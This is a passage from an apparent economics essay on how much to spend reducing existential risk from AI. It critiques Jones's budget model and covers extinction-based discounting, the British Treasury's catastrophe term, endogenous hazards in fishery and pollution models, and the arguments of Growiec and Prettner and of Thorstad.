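This planner is selfish in the sense that she counts only people alive today. Jones then adds future people equal in number to the present population, each with a whole life ahead, and the budget rises to 29.5 percent. (He describes this as tripling the value of life. Tripling gives 27.4 percent, and the 29.5 requires a newborn's life to be worth 360 years of consumption, which makes V 3.7 times as large.)

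Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that can be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The average budget is 8.1 percent of GDP for the selfish planner and 18.4 percent with the extra population. The budget is zero in a third of the runs for the selfish planner and in 15 percent of the runs with the extra population. Jones showed the same figures in a talk in August 2025, and an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) still reports an average slightly above 8 percent.

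### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

These budgets look too high even on Jones's assumptions. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. Spending that much on safety lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. A selfish planner should not spend $86,000 for that benefit, but the baseline budget comes to 1.6 years' GDP over the decade.

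The trouble seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones's risk formula credits the planner with ten years of safety spending, while the condition for the best x charges her for one. Charging her for all ten multiplies the left side of the condition by ten, so that

e^(6.93x) = 0.00347 · V · (1 − x)².

With V = 122, the right side is 0.42 at x = 0. The first dollar of safety spending returns 42 cents, so the selfish planner spends nothing. Spending would also be zero in most of the selfish simulations, rather than in a third of them.

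Jones's simpler argument doesn't have this problem. If a life is valued at $10 million, people should pay up to $100,000 each to eliminate a 1 percent risk of death. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. But Jones (2026) acknowledges in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this calculation ignores how effective the spending is. So he may still be right that selfish people should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, but only if spending reduces the risk by more than his baseline assumes.

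### From a discount rate to a number of future people

Jones chooses the number of future people directly, without deriving it from ρ, but the two are easy to connect. If population is constant and everyone lives for 80 years, one-eightieth of a population is born each year. The births in year t count for e^(-ρt)/80 of a population, and adding up all future years gives

1/(80ρ).

At ρ = 1.25 percent, this weight is exactly one population, which Jones calls a "quite limited degree of altruism". Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5 percent implies a similar weight, while Stern's 0.1 percent implies 12.5 populations.

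The table solves both versions of the condition for several planners.

| Who counts | Future populations | V, in years of consumption | Budget, Jones's condition | Budget, all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0 | 122 | 15.8 percent | 0 |
| Everyone, ρ = 3 percent | 0.42 | 258 | 23.8 percent | 0 |
| Everyone, ρ = 1.25 percent | 1 | 448 | 29.5 percent | 4.9 percent |
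| Everyone, ρ = 0.1 percent | 12.5 | 4,192 | 51.2 percent | 28.8 percent |

The formula assumes that nothing else is likely to end humanity first and that later lives are as good as the newborn's life in Jones's example. The table also keeps his 1 percent rate for the ten years before the danger arrives. Using each planner's own ρ for those years would change the budgets by about two percentage points at most.

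Under Jones's condition, V is 34 times as large in the last row as in the first, but the budget is only about three times as large. Each extra 10 percent of GDP, spent every year for the decade, halves the remaining removable risk. If V doubles, the planner can justify at most one more halving, which takes another 10 percent of GDP. A 34-fold increase is about five doublings, so it could add about 50 percentage points to the budget. It adds only 35 because consumption becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. When society gives up half its income, a dollar of consumption is worth four times as much as when it gives up nothing. The selfish budget also removes two-thirds of the removable risk, so only a third is left for the patient planner to reduce.

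Once the planner pays for all ten years, whether she spends anything depends on the weight she gives later generations. At ρ = 3 percent, the first dollar is not quite worth spending, but at ρ = 1.25 percent it is. With ρ = 0, the number of future people is infinite, and both versions push her towards giving up nearly all consumption for any reduction in risk, however small.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

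That last result is why some people who care a great deal about the far future don't want governments to base policy on that concern. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that a democratic government could not sustain such a policy, because most voters would refuse to make huge sacrifices for tiny cuts in extinction risk. They also think the policy is unnecessary, since the methods American agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules would justify far more spending on preventing catastrophes.

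Their example is a ten-year package against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research, and costs less than $400 billion. They assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With a world population below 9 billion, that saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

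Shulman and Thornley then suppose that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits at 7 percent. This test is harsh because it discounts lives at a rate meant for goods, but the benefits are still worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, and their share alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost. On assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

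The discount rate doesn't matter much here because ten years is a short time. Lowering it from 7 to 2 percent raises the benefit from $646 billion to about $1 trillion. The size of the risk reduction matters more. On the harsh assumptions, the package isn't worth its cost if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

Shulman and Thornley think concern for the far future would change government spending in three ways. Governments would pay for measures that cost too much to justify by the lives they would save in the near term. They would shift some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics, which are more likely to cause extinction. They would also build refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few of the people alive today but might save everyone who comes later. Shulman and Thornley would base funding for refuges on what citizens are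 willing to pay for the sake of later generations. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year, which they think would buy extensive refuges.

They expect the rest of the extra spending to achieve little, partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping and a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. A patient government that spends more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify would therefore find the best measures already in place and the remaining ones less useful.

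### How far money reduces the risk

Whether that is true depends on how much safety costs, and assumptions about this vary widely. In Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about $10 trillion, or a third of a year's GDP. Shulman and Thornley assume the same reduction costs $400 billion, which makes each dollar 25 times as effective. The comparison is rough because their package covers three dangers and sets aside at most $10 billion for AI.

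The next table gives the yearly budget as a share of GDP when the planner pays for all ten years. In the first two columns of results, spending a year's GDP removes 20 or 50 percent of the removable risk. The last column uses Shulman and Thornley's price.

| Who counts | 20 percent | 50 percent (Jones's baseline) | 0.1 points for $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0 | 0 | 1.3 percent |
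| Everyone, ρ = 3 percent | 0 | 0 | 1.8 percent |
| Everyone, ρ = 1.25 percent | 0 | 4.9 percent | 2.1 percent |
| Everyone, ρ = 0.1 percent | 33 percent | 29 percent | 3.4 percent |

If safety is as cheap as Shulman and Thornley assume, they are right that concern for the far future adds little, because the selfish planner already removes 90 percent of the removable risk and the most patient one removes nearly all of it. But if safety is expensive, spending depends almost entirely on ρ. When a year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk, the most patient planner gives up a third of all income for a decade to lower the risk from 1 to 0.74 percent, while the others spend nothing. For the selfish planner to spend anything, a year's GDP has to remove at least 81 percent of the removable risk, compared with 5 percent for a planner with ρ = 0.1 percent.

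None of these estimates of how much risk the spending would remove comes from data. Jones's 50 percent is a round number, and his simulations draw it evenly from 0 to 99 percent, so a year's GDP removes less than 5 percent of the removable risk in only about one run in twenty. In a rough calculation earlier in the same paper, he supposes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent, and gets a budget of 1.8 percent of GDP. In the full model, raising spending 1 percent from the baseline budget lowers the risk by 0.275 percent. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to picture a large set of worlds that fit the evidence we have, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Picturing these worlds makes the claim easier to think about but doesn't provide evidence for it.

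Asteroids are an easier case because engineers know what the spending achieves. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, guesses that the United States has halved the risk from dangerous asteroids by spending about $3 billion, including on a 2022 test in which NASA successfully changed an asteroid's path. She calculates that this budget makes sense if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. She considers whether the budget is low because people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. But she also suggests that the public has trouble judging very small risks, and most Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. The low budget is therefore weak evidence that Jones values lives too highly.

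It is unclear what money spent on AI safety would buy. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how it is developed. He put all American investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP, so a safety budget of even 5 percent would be about five times that investment. It would be hard to spend that much on researchers and computers. Much of the cost would have to be income that people give up because AI arrives later, so the planner would again have to decide how long to wait.

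## Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Stern thought that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs, but he set ρ at 0.1 percent because later people may never exist. Most defenders of equal treatment accept this reason for discounting. Henry Sidgwick allowed for it in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907 edition). He argued that when a person lives can't change the value of his happiness, but that our effects on later people, and even their existence, are less certain.

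### From a hazard to a discount rate

Let U(t) be the total wellbeing of everyone alive in year t if humanity still exists, and let T be the unknown date of extinction. A planner with no pure time preference adds up U(t) until T and then stops. Year t counts only if T comes later, which has probability S(t). With a constant hazard h, her expected total is

E[∫₀^T U(t) dt] = ∫₀^∞ S(t) · U(t) dt = ∫₀^∞ e^(-ht) · U(t) dt.

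A second planner is certain that humanity will last forever but discounts wellbeing at ρ = h. Her total is the same integral, so the two planners rank policies in the same order, as long as no policy changes the hazard.

At a constant annual hazard h, the expected time until extinction is 1/h years, or 1,000 years if h is 0.1 percent. If the hazard changes over time, the discount rate in each year equals that year's hazard. A planner who also discounts for impatience at rate ρ uses a total rate of ρ + h.

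If astronomers proved that no large asteroid could hit the Earth for a thousand years, the first planner would lower her discount rate and the second would have no reason to.

### From one person's death to everyone's

Menahem Yaari worked out the mathematics for a single person in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). Someone who may die before she can spend her savings discounts later consumption for her risk of death as well as for any impatience. But Yaari showed that insurance can cancel this effect. With a fair annuity, the savings of people who die go to those who survive, so survivors earn an extra return equal to the death rate. A saver who holds one can plan her consumption as if an early death were impossible. No insurer can offer such an annuity against extinction, because there would be no survivors to pay.

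Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal extended the argument to society in *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (1979). They used a thought experiment from William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which someone chooses for society as if she had an equal chance of turning out to be each person in it. She would want the highest average wellbeing. The thought experiment doesn't work if the number of future people is infinite, because her chances must add up to one, and equal chances would add up to infinity if each were above zero and to zero if each were zero.

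Graciela Chichilnisky, Peter Hammond and Nicholas Stern repaired it in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020). They give each person the same chance of selection, conditional on her generation coming into existence. Suppose there are two generations of ten people, and the second has a 90 percent chance of existing. The expected number of people is 10 + 9 = 19. Each person in the first generation has a 1 in 19 chance of selection, and each person in the second has 0.9 times that chance. The second generation's wellbeing therefore gets 90 percent as much weight as the first's, even though everyone who comes to exist has the same chance of selection.

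Their result rests on three conditions:

1. A person's utility has an upper and a lower limit.
2. Never existing has one fixed utility, which they set to zero.
3. Extinction is likely enough, and population growth slow enough, that the expected total number of people is finite and stays below a fixed bound.

The sum of all generations' wellbeing, weighted by each generation's chance of existing, is then finite. Maximising it treats people equally and gives the planner no reason to abandon her plan later, even if her policies affect how many people are born.

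The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that a ranking of *all* infinite streams of wellbeing has to favour earlier generations if it is continuous and responds to every gain. Arrow called this a "crushing answer" to people who wanted no time preference. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern avoid Koopmans's result by ranking only futures that are likely enough to end.

The third condition fails if the hazard stays at 0.1 percent and population grows by 0.1 percent a year or more forever. It also fails if the hazard falls towards zero too quickly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving forever, which makes the expected number of people infinite, so extinction risk alone would not give a finite total. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern reply that humanity's extinction is certain, since the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. With η = 1, Stern's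 own choice in the *Review*, utility rises and falls without limit, so the first condition fails unless consumption has limits.

### Where 0.1 percent came from

Stern treated extinction as a random event with a constant yearly chance and calculated what several rates would imply for humanity's survival. He then chose 0.1 percent because it seemed defensible, without estimating it from data. That rate implies a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century (1 − e^(-0.1)). Nordhaus's 1.5 percent would imply a 78 percent chance if it reflected only extinction risk, so extinction risk can't plausibly account for all of it.

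Stern admitted that even 9.5 percent seemed high, and that humanity's survival until now would be remarkable if the risk had always been so large. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(-200), or less than one in 10^86. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this kind of reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) to conclude from our species' 200,000 years that the natural risk is probably below one in 87,000 a year. The longer record of the genus *Homo* gave them the tighter bound of one in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. But our long survival of asteroids and volcanoes is little evidence of the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which are less than a century old.

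Other people think Stern's number is too low. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed participants at an Oxford conference in 2008, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced lower medians of 6 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests.

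A probability P over a number of years implies a constant yearly hazard of −ln(1 − P) divided by that number of years. The last column shows the value of the future if yearly wellbeing stays constant and the hazard is the only reason to discount.

| Estimate | Chance of extinction | Yearly hazard | Years' worth of present wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, natural causes only | below 1 in 87,000 a year | below 0.0012 percent | over 87,000 |
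| Superforecasters | 1 percent by 2100 | 0.013 percent | 7,800 |
| Specialists in the same tournament | 6 percent by 2100 | 0.08 percent | 1,300 |
| Stern | 9.5 percent in 100 years | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| Ord | 1 in 6 in 100 years | 0.18 percent | 550 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 19 percent by 2100 | 0.23 percent | 440 |

Stern's figure falls within the range of estimates that include human-made risks, but those estimates are all judgments, so their agreement doesn't show that his figure is correct. Ord's figure also covers disasters that leave survivors with no hope of recovery, so his estimate for extinction alone would be lower.

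Whether the hazard stays constant matters even more than how large it is. Ord thinks we live in an unusually dangerous period that humanity could get through. If his one-in-six risk applies for a century and the hazard then drops to one in 87,000 a year, the future would be worth about 72,600 years of present wellbeing, compared with 550 if the risk never fell. Someone can therefore be very pessimistic about this century and still have almost no reason to discount the centuries after it.

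### The catastrophe term in the British discount rate

The Green Book, the British government's guide to judging public projects, explicitly allows for catastrophe in its discount rate. HM Treasury's February 2026 supplement, *Discounting*, gets a rate of 3.5 percent by adding 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for "catastrophic risk" (labelled L), and 2 percent for rising wealth.

The Treasury uses L to cover more than human extinction, including, for example, disruption from natural disasters that have no direct connection to the project. If L were the hazard of extinction alone, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of disappearing within a century. L also includes a small premium because projects tend to pay off most when people are already doing well. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, describe L as a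 mixture, in unspecified amounts, of existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete.

The mixture affects how the government values lives. For health, the February guidance removes the wealth term but keeps L, which leaves a rate of 1.5 percent for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. A year of healthy life a century from now therefore gets 28 percent of the weight of one today. L accounts for most of that reduction, even though its components don't all justify the same discount.

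A project can fail without humanity going extinct. If a flood barrier has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming useless, its expected benefits shrink by 1 percent a year, but that is no reason to discount the benefits of a hospital. In an economic model of AI catastrophe, the chance that a safety method stops working on later systems belongs in the estimate of how much safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe, not in the discount rate.

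A person's own risk of death is a reason for her to discount the future. If she cares only about herself and faces a 1 percent yearly risk of ordinary death and a 0.1 percent yearly risk of dying in an extinction, she discounts at about 1.1 percent a year. *The Paradox of Doom* showed that, for a planner who counts everyone, births can replace the ordinary deaths, so only the 0.1 percent extinction risk remains as a reason to discount.

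A disaster that leaves survivors poorer can justify a lower discount rate on consumption. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe halves everyone's consumption before year 50, and η is 2. An extra dollar in year 50 is worth four times as much if the catastrophe has happened, so its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times its value without the risk. A 10 percent chance of extinction would instead lower it to 0.9 times. The planner should therefore save more for a disaster that people will survive, and less if there may be nobody left to use the savings. The weight on wellbeing stays at 1 in the disaster people survive, because they are still there to experience it.

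HM Treasury has blurred this distinction. In a policy paper on the discount rate, it wrote that a high L implies that "society should consume relatively more in the near-term" because of the risk of "material negative shocks". This is right if the shocks kill everyone or destroy what people have saved. Otherwise, as Freeman and Groom point out, the prospect of severe shocks gives people a strong reason to save as a precaution, which lowers the discount rate.

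Their June 2026 review recommended keeping L at 1 percent but redefining it as a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. The rate would no longer cover individual mortality, and analysts would include obsolescence in their estimates of a project's benefits. Freeman and Groom also subtracted half a percentage point from the risk-free rate to account for rare disasters. With pure time preference of 0.5 percent, η of 1.25 and growth of 1.5 percent, the formula gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent. They rounded this to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, surveys and foreign guidelines, and the 1 percent premium brings the total to 3 percent.

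For projects that pay off mainly in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation, they recommended a premium of minus 0.5 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.5 percent. A benefit 30 years away then keeps 64 percent of its value instead of 41 percent.

The government has since cut the headline rate to 3 percent. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The new rate matches the review's total, which suggests that L remains at 1 percent. But ministers could have adopted that total without adopting the new meaning of L.

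Under the new meaning, L would no longer be an estimate of the chance that humanity disappears. That seems right for choosing between roads and hospitals. A decision about AI would need to account for that chance, but Freeman and Groom don't want analysts to use the standard rates for such decisions anyway. They recommend an explicit analysis of welfare for effects more than 125 years away and for projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate.

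### Counting each hazard once

The welfare sum W multiplies each year's wellbeing by both e^(-ρt) and S(t). A modeller can include a constant background hazard in either factor, but including it in both would count it twice.

Suppose a modeler follows Stern and sets ρ at 0.1 percent to allow for extinction. She then adds a survival probability, S(t) = e^(-0.001t), to represent nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids. Her ρ already covers these dangers, so her model discounts at 0.2 percent when it should discount at 0.1 percent. With constant wellbeing, the future is worth 500 years of the present instead of 1,000. With Jones's value of life, η = 2 and a constant population, this double counting nearly doubles the highest extinction risk she would accept for an immediate singularity, from 0.7 to 1.3 percent.

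The mistake is harder to spot when the hazard comes from an estimate of total risk. Ord's one in six includes a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe from AI. A modeller who converts the whole one in six into a yearly rate and then models AI risk separately counts AI twice. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all those other than AI is (5/6)/(9/10), or 92.6 percent, which corresponds to a hazard of 0.077 percent a year. At this rate, the future is worth about 1,300 years of present wellbeing, compared with 550 at Ord's full rate. Cutting a one-time AI risk by one percentage point is then worth 13 years instead of 5.5.

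Rates taken from financial markets can also include an extinction hazard, because investors who fear extinction demand a higher return. Suppose a safe bond yields 3 percent, η is 1 and growth (g) is 2 percent. Subtracting ηg leaves 1 percent. If investors expect an extinction hazard of 0.2 percent a year, that 1 percent is the sum of the hazard and a ρ of 0.8 percent. A modeller who includes the hazard separately should therefore set ρ to 0.8 percent rather than 1 percent.

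A planner can also make the opposite mistake and leave the extinction hazard out entirely. If she sets ρ to zero on moral grounds, she still has to include the background dangers in the survival probability S(t). Otherwise, she will treat years that humanity may not live to see as certain. The risk from AI belongs in S(t) too, because AI policy can change that risk and a discount rate fixed in advance would not reflect the change.

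## When AI policy itself changes the risk

Economists call a hazard exogenous if the policy under study can't change it, and endogenous if it can. Extinction risk is exogenous to the decision to build a road, so a planner can add it to her discount rate. But AI policy may raise or lower that risk, in which case her discount rate depends on the policy she is evaluating.

Suppose that ρ is 0.1 percent, the hazard is 1 percent a year and yearly wellbeing is constant. A safety programme would end the hazard for good but reduce everyone's wellbeing by 1 percent in every future year. A planner who fixes her discount rate at 1.1 percent values the future at 91 years' worth of present wellbeing without the programme and 90 with it, so she turns it down. If she fixes the rate at 0.1 percent, she gets 1,000 and 990 and turns it down again. The correct figures are 91 without the programme and 990 with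 it, because the programme lowers the rate from 1.1 to 0.1 percent. Any fixed rate leaves out this reduction, which is the programme's only benefit.

A fixed discount rate also overstates the value of dangerous technology. Suppose an AI raises wellbeing by 10 percent forever but also raises the hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year. The discount rate, ρ plus the hazard, should then rise from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The value of the future falls from 500 years' worth of current wellbeing (1/0.002) to 367 (1.1/0.003), a loss of 27 percent. If the rate is kept at 0.2 percent, the calculation shows a 10 percent gain instead.

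### What a lower hazard is worth

The correct method keeps the hazard in the survival probability, S(t), and works out how a policy changes it. Suppose that a policy lowers the hazard for a short time around year t and so removes a small risk, δ. Nothing changes before t. At every later date, humanity is about 1 + δ times as likely to be alive as it would have been. The gain is therefore

δ · ∫ₜ^∞ e^(-ρs) · S(s) · U(s) ds = δ · e^(-ρt) · S(t) · V(t),

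where U(s) is again the total wellbeing of everyone alive in year s, and V(t) is the value of the future from year t onwards, given that humanity is still alive then. Cutting the hazard in year t is worth S(t) times the value of the future from t, discounted at ρ for the wait. The formula includes S(t) because a safety measure in 2080 helps only if humanity gets to 2080.

With constant wellbeing and a constant hazard, V is 1/(ρ + h) years' worth of present wellbeing. If ρ is 0.1 percent and h is 1 percent, removing a one-time risk of one percentage point today is worth 0.9 years of everyone's wellbeing, and removing the same risk 50 years from now is worth 0.5 years.

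The formula also implies that safety measures at different dates make each other more valuable. Preventing a catastrophe today raises the chance that anyone will benefit from a treaty in 2060, and expecting a good treaty in 2060 raises the value of surviving until then. Measures against the same danger at the same time usually make each other less valuable, as with Shulman and Thornley's safer laboratories and early detection, where each leaves less risk for the other to reduce.

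### Nuclear waste, fisheries and the climate

Environmental economists studied endogenous hazards long before anyone applied them to AI. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, defined a catastrophe as an event that reduces society's utility to zero. In her first model, nuclear power adds to a stock of radioactive waste, and a catastrophe happens if the stock exceeds an unpredictable threshold, though society can recover. In her second model, society uses up a resource of unknown size that has no substitute, and utility stays at zero once the resource runs out. This model multiplies utility by the chance that some of the resource is left, which plays the same role as S(t). Cropper compared this chance to a discount rate that increases over time, but the planner controls it by choosing how fast to extract the resource.

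Her waste model can have more than one steady state. Once there is a lot of waste, each extra unit adds less to the chance of disaster than the last, so a planner who starts there may gain little by cleaning up. This was an early sign that greater danger can weaken the case for reducing it.

In later models, the disaster is permanent. *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) lets its probability depend on the concentration of pollution. *Accounting for Global Warming Risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) instead assumes that the disaster occurs when pollution crosses an unknown threshold. Models like these give no single answer on whether the threat should make a planner pollute less.

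Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, explain why, using a fishery that may collapse for good. Let s be the stock of fish, G(s) its natural growth in a year, r the discount rate and h(s) the yearly chance of collapse, which is lower when there are more fish. The best steady stock satisfies

G'(s) = r + h(s) + h'(s) · G(s) / (r + h(s)).

Adding h(s) to the discount rate is a reason to catch more fish now, before they disappear. The last term is negative because having more fish reduces the danger, which is a reason to leave more in the sea.

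Suppose the stock s, measured as a share of the most fish the habitat can hold, grows by s(1 − s) a year, and r is 5 percent. With no risk of collapse, the manager keeps the stock at 47.5 percent of that maximum. A fixed 5 percent yearly chance of collapse lowers this to 45 percent. But if the chance falls steadily from 10 percent a year when the fishery is almost empty to zero when it is full, she keeps the stock at 59 percent. If fishing barely affected the risk, she would keep it close to 45 percent.

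Polasky and colleagues get a clearer answer when the disaster only makes the fish grow more slowly. A fixed hazard then doesn't change how the manager acts beforehand, while an endogenous one always makes the manager more careful. According to *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025), later work found that the second result can reverse if the manager doesn't much mind large swings in the catch.

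De Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, found a similar contrast for pollution. A fixed chance of "doomsday", after which nothing has any value, makes their planner pollute more. If people survive the disaster but pollution then does far more damage, the planner cuts emissions, and aims for almost no pollution as that damage becomes extreme. The planner behaves differently because life in a damaged world can be worse than doomsday, which the model values at zero. A planner who considers only extinction from AI may therefore be less cautious than one who also considers people surviving in terrible conditions.

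Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, brought the hazard h into the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. In their model, h rises with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, and the best policy for a growing economy is to stop emissions completely after a finite time. This holds even though adding h to the Ramsey rule raises the discount rate, which at first seems to weaken the case for early action. Without regulation, emissions rise to the highest profitable level and stay there.

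Households in that model account for the hazard when they decide how much to save, but they assume they can't change it, and firms consider only their current profits. By contrast, a leading AI company may be able to change the risk noticeably on its own, though it would still bear only a small part of the loss.

### Does more risk weaken the case for prevention?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that the greater the threat of extinction, the less reason people have to invest in avoiding it. They first work out how much different people would discount the future if death and extinction were the only reasons to do so. In the table, m is the yearly risk of ordinary death and b is the birth rate. The two right-hand columns assume that m is 1 percent and that births replace deaths.

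| What the person cares about | Weight on next year relative to this year | Discount rate if h = 0.1 percent | Discount rate if h = 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own life | (1 − h)(1 − m) | 1.1 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Copies of her genes | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | 0.6 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Her dynasty | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Everyone, as a social planner | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) in the long run | 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent |

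The exponent α is below 1 because a child carries only half of each parent's genes, so a birth doesn't fully make up for a death. The calculations use α = 0.5. Someone who cares about the average wellbeing of her dynasty, regardless of its size, discounts at h whatever the birth and death rates are.

A higher extinction hazard adds 0.9 percentage points to every rate in the table. The selfish person's rate nearly doubles, while the rate for the dynasty and the planner rises tenfold, because births offset every risk they face except extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take extinction more seriously will become more impatient and invest less in prevention, which will make extinction even more likely.

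The first step is right, but the second doesn't follow from the model, because the hazard is constant and nobody can pay to lower it. To test the claim, we have to add that choice. The next table shows how much several policies add to the future, measured in years of present wellbeing, when ρ is 0.1 percent, yearly wellbeing is constant and the hazard is either 0.1 or 1 percent a year.

| Policy | Gain if h = 0.1 percent | Gain if h = 1 percent |
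|---|---|---|
| Remove a separate one-time risk of one percentage point | 5 years | 0.9 years |
| Cut this year's hazard by a tenth | 0.05 years | 0.09 years |
| Cut the hazard by a tenth in every year | 26 years | 9 years |
| End the hazard for good | 500 years | 909 years |

The claim holds in the first row, where policy removes a one-time risk of one percentage point, which might come from the release of a single AI system. Removing that risk is worth less when the yearly hazard is high, because humanity will probably not last long anyway.

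In the second row, a higher hazard again makes the future worth less, but it also makes a one-tenth cut larger. The gain is 0.1 × h/(ρ + h), which rises with h. Eliminating the hazard is also worth more when the hazard is higher.

The third row is closest to how safety research might work. In Gan's model, which builds on the environmental literature, research adds to a stock of safety knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI system by the same proportion. A permanent cut of a tenth leaves most of the danger in place, and at a hazard of 1 percent the remaining danger soon erases much of the cut's benefit. At these values of ρ and h, a permanent cut is worth more at the higher hazard than at the lower one only if it exceeds nine-tenths. A pessimist therefore has less reason than an optimist to fund small improvements and more reason to look for a solution that nearly eliminates the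 hazard. Even for the pessimist, though, knowledge that lowers the hazard by a tenth every year is worth about a hundred times as much as a cut of a tenth that lasts only one year.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox. If people believed that a measure would really lower the risk, they could approve it and also lower their estimate of the hazard. Their examples are pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities and some kinds of safety research. But prevention is meant to lower the risk, so the exception covers nearly every preventive measure that anyone would propose. The paradox applies better to investments that pay off late and don't change the hazard, such as a sea wall. With ρ = 0.1 percent, a benefit 50 years away keeps 90 percent of its weight when the hazard h is 0.1 percent and 58 percent when h is 1 percent.

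They also suggest that admitting the risk could be counterproductive, since governments now act as if it were about zero. But a planner who thinks the hazard is zero sees no point in reducing it. If she raises her estimate to 0.1 percent, she will be willing to pay something to cut this year's hazard by a tenth, and at 1 percent she will be willing to pay more.

### Thorstad's argument

A similar calculation led the philosopher David Thorstad to question whether reducing extinction risk is as valuable as many people assume. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) considers people who believe both that the risk this century is high, say 20 percent, and that reducing it has astronomical value. He argues that the first belief usually undermines the second, even though it seems to support it.

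His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, has no pure time preference. Every century has the same value and carries the same extinction risk, p, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. Measured in centuries' worth of wellbeing, the future is worth

(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + … = (1 − p)/p.

That is 4 centuries at a risk of 20 percent and 999 at a risk of 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from p to (1 − f)p, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fp. If humanity survives, it gets this century and everything after it, which is worth 1 + (1 − p)/p = 1/p. The gain is therefore

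fp × 1/p = f.

The risk p cancels, so halving it is worth half a century of wellbeing whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. Even eliminating the risk for this century is worth only one century of wellbeing. Removing a fixed number of percentage points is worth that number divided by p, so the gain is a hundred times smaller at a risk of 20 percent than at 0.2 percent.

These results match the previous table, where the gain from cutting one year's hazard by a tenth rose with h only because ρ was above zero. With ρ = 0, the gain would be 0.1 years at any hazard.

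Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the astronomical value:

- If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, a cut of a tenth in this century's risk is worth half a century at p = 20 percent and 50 centuries at 0.2 percent.
- If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at 20 percent and almost 50,000 at 0.2 percent.
- If we could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, that would be worth 0.56 centuries at 20 percent. Cutting it by nine-tenths in every century would be worth 45.

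Growth helps, but it helps optimists far more than pessimists.

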